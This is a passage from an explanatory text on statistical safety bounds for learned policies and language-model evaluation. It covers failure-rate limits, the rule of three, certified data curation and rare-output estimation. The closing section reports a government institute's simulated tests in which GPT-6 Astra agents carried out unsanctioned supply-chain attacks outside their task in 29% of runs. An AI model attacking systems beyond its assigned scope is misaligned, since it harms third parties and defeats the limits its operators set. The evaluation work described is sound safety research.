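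In the simplest example, a mentor always follows one of 16 known rules. The learner can ask the mentor whenever the remaining rules disagree and act when they all agree. Each answer rules out at least one rule, so the learner asks at most 15 times and never acts differently from the mentor. (The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has to handle much larger classes of rules.) This guarantee can fail if the mentor follows a rule outside the 16, because the remaining rules may all agree on a fatal action, which the learner will then take without asking.

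The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor will also be careless. In a 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues extended the positive result to tasks where actions affect later states and some changes are irreversible, which are closer to the robot tasks considered here.

### When the critic is wrong

The methods differ most when an estimate is badly wrong. In the earlier mug task, the handle grip always fails and never appears in the log. Suppose a critic learned from that log estimates the risk of a handle grip at 1%. The base policy for SPoRt tries the handle grip once in 1,000 attempts.

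| Rule | Largest share of handle grips it allows |
|---|---|
| Safety critic with a threshold of 5% | 100% |
| Dead-end cap | 99% |
| Dead-end cap using the worst 10% of outcomes | 90% |
| Policy ratio with α = 1.1 | 0.11% |

Deliberate overestimation could help with the first three rules by raising the estimate for actions missing from the log. How much it raises the estimate depends on the network, and the critic's output would not show if the estimate was still too low. A learner with a mentor would be safe here if it treated the handle as unfamiliar and asked the mentor, but not if it wrongly assumed that the handle was similar to the body of the mug.

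With fewer trial runs of the base policy, B is larger and the policy-ratio bound is less useful, but the bound remains valid at the stated confidence. This makes the ratio the most dependable of these rules for short tasks with a reasonably safe starting policy. An engineer can also use a critic to choose among the policies that the ratio allows. A wrong critic may make the robot perform worse, but it cannot invalidate the bound.

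## Counting failures in trial runs, and actions too rare to count

The policy-ratio bound takes the base policy's failure rate from trial runs, and an engineer can count failures the same way for any policy that is cheap and safe enough to run. An upper limit on the failure rate is also an upper limit on the probability that an episode contains a catastrophic action, since every such episode is a failure. Counting requires no Q-function, class prior or coverage coefficient.

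### The exact limit and the rule of three

Suppose a policy fails in k of n independent runs. The *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ:

Σⱼ (n choose j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k.

With δ = 0.05, the limit holds with 95% confidence. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) give the solution as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software can compute. They use it because the guarantee holds for every n and every p. The common normal approximation is unreliable for rare events, and it gives a margin of error of zero when the trials contain no failures.

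Kalashnikov and colleagues' grasping robot failed in about 29 of 714 test attempts. The exact 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 5.5%, while Hoeffding's inequality gives about 9%.

If a policy never fails in n runs, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, so the limit is 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence this is very close to 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With no failures in 714 runs, the limit would be 0.42%.

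An engineer can also count one kind of failure separately. If none of the 29 failed grasps had injured anyone, the limit on the rate of injuries would be 0.42%, and the limit on all failures would still be 5.5%.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure. Kalashnikov and colleagues gathered some 580,000 attempts in four months, so at that pace the test would take about 21 months. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car company that considers one accident worse than the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same rule, the company would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show with the same confidence that the car is worth deploying.

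### Many uses of the same policy

A small risk per run can become a large one over many runs. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

At a failure rate of 0.42%, the chance of at least one failure is 4% in 10 uses, 34% in 100, and 95% in 714. The last figure follows from how the limit is calculated. After n clean runs, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so a policy with failure rate p has a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next n uses. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any failure in m uses is at most 10%, an engineer needs about 28 × m clean runs.

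The same test can also support a less discouraging conclusion. If a policy has probability x of completing n runs without failing, the probability that it does so and then fails at least once in the next n runs is x(1 − x), which is never more than 25%. However, this limit applies to the probability of both events together, so if most of the policies a company tests are bad, more than a quarter of those that pass may fail later.

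If every use has failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure in m uses is at most mp, even if the failures have a common cause. Independence matters more when estimating p, because a common cause can make the trial runs much less informative than the same number of independent runs.

Suppose 1% of warehouses have lighting that makes the policy fail every time, and it never fails anywhere else. An engineer who runs 714 clean trials in one warehouse has tested only that warehouse's lighting. The rule of three would give a limit of 0.42%, but the failure rate across warehouses is 1%. If a company uses the policy 100 times in a single new warehouse, there is a 1% chance that it fails all 100 times, and otherwise it never fails. If the company uses it once in each of 100 new warehouses, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

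### The same policy with noisy sensors

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the trials, so GS and colleagues repeat the test under different conditions. Their method is meant for a buyer who can send observations to a policy and receive actions but cannot inspect the policy.

Under one definition, an episode is a failure if the policy does not complete the task or if its total safety cost exceeds a set budget. Counting both prevents a policy from looking safe because it ends episodes early, or looking capable because it ignores safety. For example, one policy for a four-legged robot failed at the task in only 1.5% of episodes but exceeded the safety budget in 99.8%.

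The researchers tested policies from four training algorithms on three simulated tasks, with 10,000 episodes for each policy and setting. A policy passed if the upper limit on its failure rate was at most 5%. The researchers divided the allowed error among the nine noise settings in each group so that all nine limits would hold at once with 90% confidence.

Only 2 of the 12 policies passed without noise. Their failure rates were 0.8% and 2.9%, with upper limits of 1.0% and 3.3%. A third policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, but its upper limit was 5.1%, so it did not pass. If the researchers had tested that policy in only one setting, its 90% limit would have been about 4.9%, and it would have passed.

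The policy with the 0.8% failure rate controlled the four-legged robot. When the researchers added random noise to its observations, at the lower of their two noise levels, its failure rate rose to 91%. A limit of 1.0%, which was correct without the noise, was therefore too low by a factor of about 90 with it. The extra failures were all failures at the task. The robot never exceeded its safety budget in the noisy setting, so by that measure the noise did not make the policy more dangerous.

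What GS and colleagues call adversarial perturbations, at a nominal size of 0.06, raised the same policy's failure rate to only 3.1%, whereas random noise at 0.05 raised it to 91%. Either the two scales are not comparable or the search for harmful perturbations was weak, so passing the adversarial test is poor evidence that the policy can handle the worst case. GS and colleagues ran all the tests in simulation and leave tests in real deployments to later work.

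GS and colleagues also calculate how many runs a buyer needs to show that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, at 90% confidence in a single setting:

| Failures observed | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 10 | 306 |
| 100 | 2,275 |

One proposal is for buyers to start with a small test and add runs only if the policy still has a chance of passing. This saves effort, but it can invalidate the confidence level. Suppose the buyer checks after 45, 77 and 105 runs and accepts the policy the first time it meets the requirement in the table. A policy that fails exactly 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of passing the first check, but a 17.6% chance of passing at least one of the three. The buyer should either fix the number of runs in advance or divide the allowed probability of wrongly accepting a policy among the planned checks.

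### A certificate for the training data

Getting a certificate with a confidence level doesn't require running the policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) certifies the data on which a policy trains. The method is for logs that don't record safety costs as numbers, but where a person can still judge which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode went over its safety budget.

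1. A network learns from the comparisons to score each state for safety.
2. Each logged episode receives the average score of its states.
3. A person labels 200 randomly chosen episodes as within the budget or over it.
4. A statistical test uses those labels to choose a score threshold, and the method keeps the episodes above it.
5. A policy learns to imitate the episodes that remain.

The test resembles the binomial limit but counts unsafe episodes in the log instead of failures by the new policy. Haroon and Fleming allow at most 25% of the selected episodes to be unsafe, with an error probability of 10%. They first try a threshold that keeps the top 15% of scores, so about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes lie above it. In a large log, the selection would pass if at most four of those 30 were unsafe. They then test lower thresholds until one fails. If the first threshold fails, they issue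 no certificate and train on a cautious selection instead.

As with the 25% figure for clean runs, the guarantee limits a joint probability. The chance that the method issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong is at most 10%. Haroon and Fleming point out that if the method rarely certifies a particular log, more than 10% of the certificates it does issue could be wrong.

In tests on 15 simulated tasks, the method produced certificates for four. The policies stayed within the safety budget on 12 tasks, including all four certified ones. That is a good result for 200 yes-or-no labels. It matches the result of imitating the episodes known to be safe, which requires a label for every episode.

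Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that the certificate does not limit how often the policy is unsafe. Even a policy that reproduced the selected episodes exactly could exceed the budget a quarter of the time. A policy that imitates them imperfectly can also reach states that never appear in them, as in Sokolov's three-state task.

Their own comparison shows that safe training data are not enough. They trained policies only on episodes whose true costs were within the budget. On a task called PointButton2, the policies' average cost was about 33, against a budget of 25. On Swimmer, it was 37 against a budget of 20, but this is weaker evidence because the results varied a lot between training runs.

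In the experiments, a policy also counts as safe if its *average* cost per episode is within the budget. If nine episodes have no cost and one has a cost of 200, the average is 20, so a policy can meet a budget of 20 and still exceed it in 10% of episodes. Putting an upper bound on that percentage requires running the policy and counting the episodes that exceed the budget.

### Directing tests at likely failures

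Uesato and colleagues try to reduce the number of runs by choosing starting conditions in which the policy is likely to fail. They train a network, f(x), to predict the probability of failure from starting condition x. A good policy fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they train f on failures that earlier versions of the policy made during training.

The simplest use of the risk predictions is to search for a failure. The method samples many starting conditions, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the policy fails. The table gives the median number of runs needed across five policies for each of two simulated tasks.

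| Task | Random starting conditions | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Keeping a humanoid robot standing | 110,000 | 33 |

For the humanoid, rerunning the starting conditions that had led to failures during training took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure. The predictor must therefore have learned something about which positions are difficult, beyond remembering old failures.

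To estimate the failure rate, the method samples starting conditions in proportion to their usual frequency times √f(x). It then corrects for this sampling by giving each result an importance weight, which is the condition's usual frequency divided by its frequency in the test. The weights cover only the starting condition, so they do not multiply over the steps of an episode.

The square root gives the most precise estimate when f is correct. If f is wrong, the estimate is still correct on average, as long as the test can include every condition in which the policy might fail. Only the relative sizes of the predictions matter, so overestimating every risk by a factor of ten doesn't change the estimate.

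The estimate is correct on average, but it can be too low in any one set of tests, so it is not an upper bound. Suppose one starting condition in 10,000 has a mirrored floor, on which the policy always falls, but the predictor rates mirrored floors as safe, so they make up only one in a million tests. In 10,000 tests, the policy has a 99% chance of never meeting one, in which case the estimate leaves out this source of failure. If a mirrored floor does appear, the failure has a weight of 100 and adds 1% to the estimate, although the true contribution is 0.01%. The average over all possible test sets is correct because a few large overestimates balance many underestimates.

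Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes earlier versions of the policy fail in ways related to the failures of the final one. If training removes the old weaknesses and introduces a new one, the predictor will select the wrong cases to test.

An engineer can get a bound without that assumption by choosing half the test conditions at random in their usual proportions and the rest with the predictor. Every condition then appears at least half as often as usual, so n clean runs give a limit of about 6/n. That is twice the limit from ordinary testing, because the runs chosen with the predictor don't count toward the guarantee. The predictor can make failures much easier to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of clean runs needed for a given bound unless the engineer knows where failures are possible. If the engineer could prove that a policy fails only in a known 1% of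 starting conditions, n clean runs there would limit the overall failure rate to about 0.03/n.

### Rare outputs of language models

An evaluator testing a language model can use more than the outcomes of trial runs. The model gives a score, called a *logit*, to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). An evaluator with access to these scores can see how close the model came to an output it did not produce.

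*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a small language model produces a particular token on inputs from a precisely defined distribution, when the model always chooses the token with the highest logit. One group of methods uses importance sampling to look for inputs that produce the rare token. Another, called activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's logits and calculates how often the rare token should have the highest logit, even if it never did in the sample.

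For example, suppose the rare token's logit is on average 10 points below the highest one, with a standard deviation of 2. If the gap follows a normal distribution, the rare token has the highest logit about 3 times in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 2.5, this happens about 3 times in 100,000, or roughly 100 times as often. The data near the average may fit both curves fairly well, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat extrapolation, and that both beat ordinary sampling.

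Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate across queries instead. They estimate the probability that the model responds with a harmful behaviour to each query in a sample, then study how the largest probability grows with the number of queries. Suppose the largest probability is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000 queries and one in 10,000 among 10,000 queries. If that trend continued, a million queries would include one with a 1% chance of producing the behaviour.

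A company may test thousands of queries before release and receive billions afterwards, and this method addresses that gap. Jones and colleagues report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. The forecast assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample and that the trend in the most dangerous ones continues. A new way of misusing the model could make both assumptions false.

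The methods of Wu and Hilton and of Jones and colleagues, like the risk estimator of Uesato and colleagues, produce estimates. They can reveal a risk that ordinary tests would miss, but a low estimate does not show with a known level of confidence that the risk is low.

### A measured rate for a language-model agent

A language-model *agent* uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, for example by running commands on a computer. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents attacked software projects outside their task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran the tests in simulation, where the agents had no access to real systems.

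The researchers used an automated process to write 100 scenarios in which an agent was given a difficult cybersecurity exercise, and ran each scenario five times for up to 200 turns. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage of an attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5, which they tested on fewer scenarios. If the GPT-5.5 test had consisted of 50 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate would have been 5.8%, so a result of zero would not have shown that GPT-5.5 was much safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

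Five runs of one scenario sample only one of the situations an agent might face. If we treat each of the 100 scenarios as one observation, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, so Astra's rate would be at most about 41% for scenarios written in the same way.

That limit would not apply to scenarios written differently. The researchers took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks in early tests and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. With the same model, the number of runs with the most serious behaviour fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49. If those 49 runs were independent, the 95% limit would be about 18%, which is well below the 52% rate in the same scenarios without that sentence.

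Several features of the test could make its rates higher or lower than those in ordinary use:

- The process that wrote the scenarios had guidance on which situations were likely to produce the behaviour, and the researchers switched off OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks. Both probably raised the rate.
- Some runs ended before the agent could complete an attack, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.
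- Astra often asked for permission and always received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. A human supervisor might have refused.
- Astra sometimes recognised that parts of its environment were simulated. Souly and colleagues think that this may explain some of the attacks, but they do not know how much it changed the rate.

To estimate a deployment rate from this test, an engineer would need to know how often similar situations arise. If such situations made up one task in 10,000 and the 29% rate applied to them, they would contribute about 29 attacks per million tasks. The other 999,900 tasks could add any number of other kinds of failure, which the test did not try to measure. Even an exact rate for one kind of scenario is therefore not an upper bound on the overall rate.

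A revision to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

AISI based its scenarios on attacks that agents had carried out in earlier incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes another set of 100 simulated scenarios, which AISI built after an incident in its own tests of a different model. Using known failures makes sense for the same reason that Uesato and colleagues learn from earlier policies, and it has the same weakness. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considers it an open technical question how to find failures that have not occurred in previous models.
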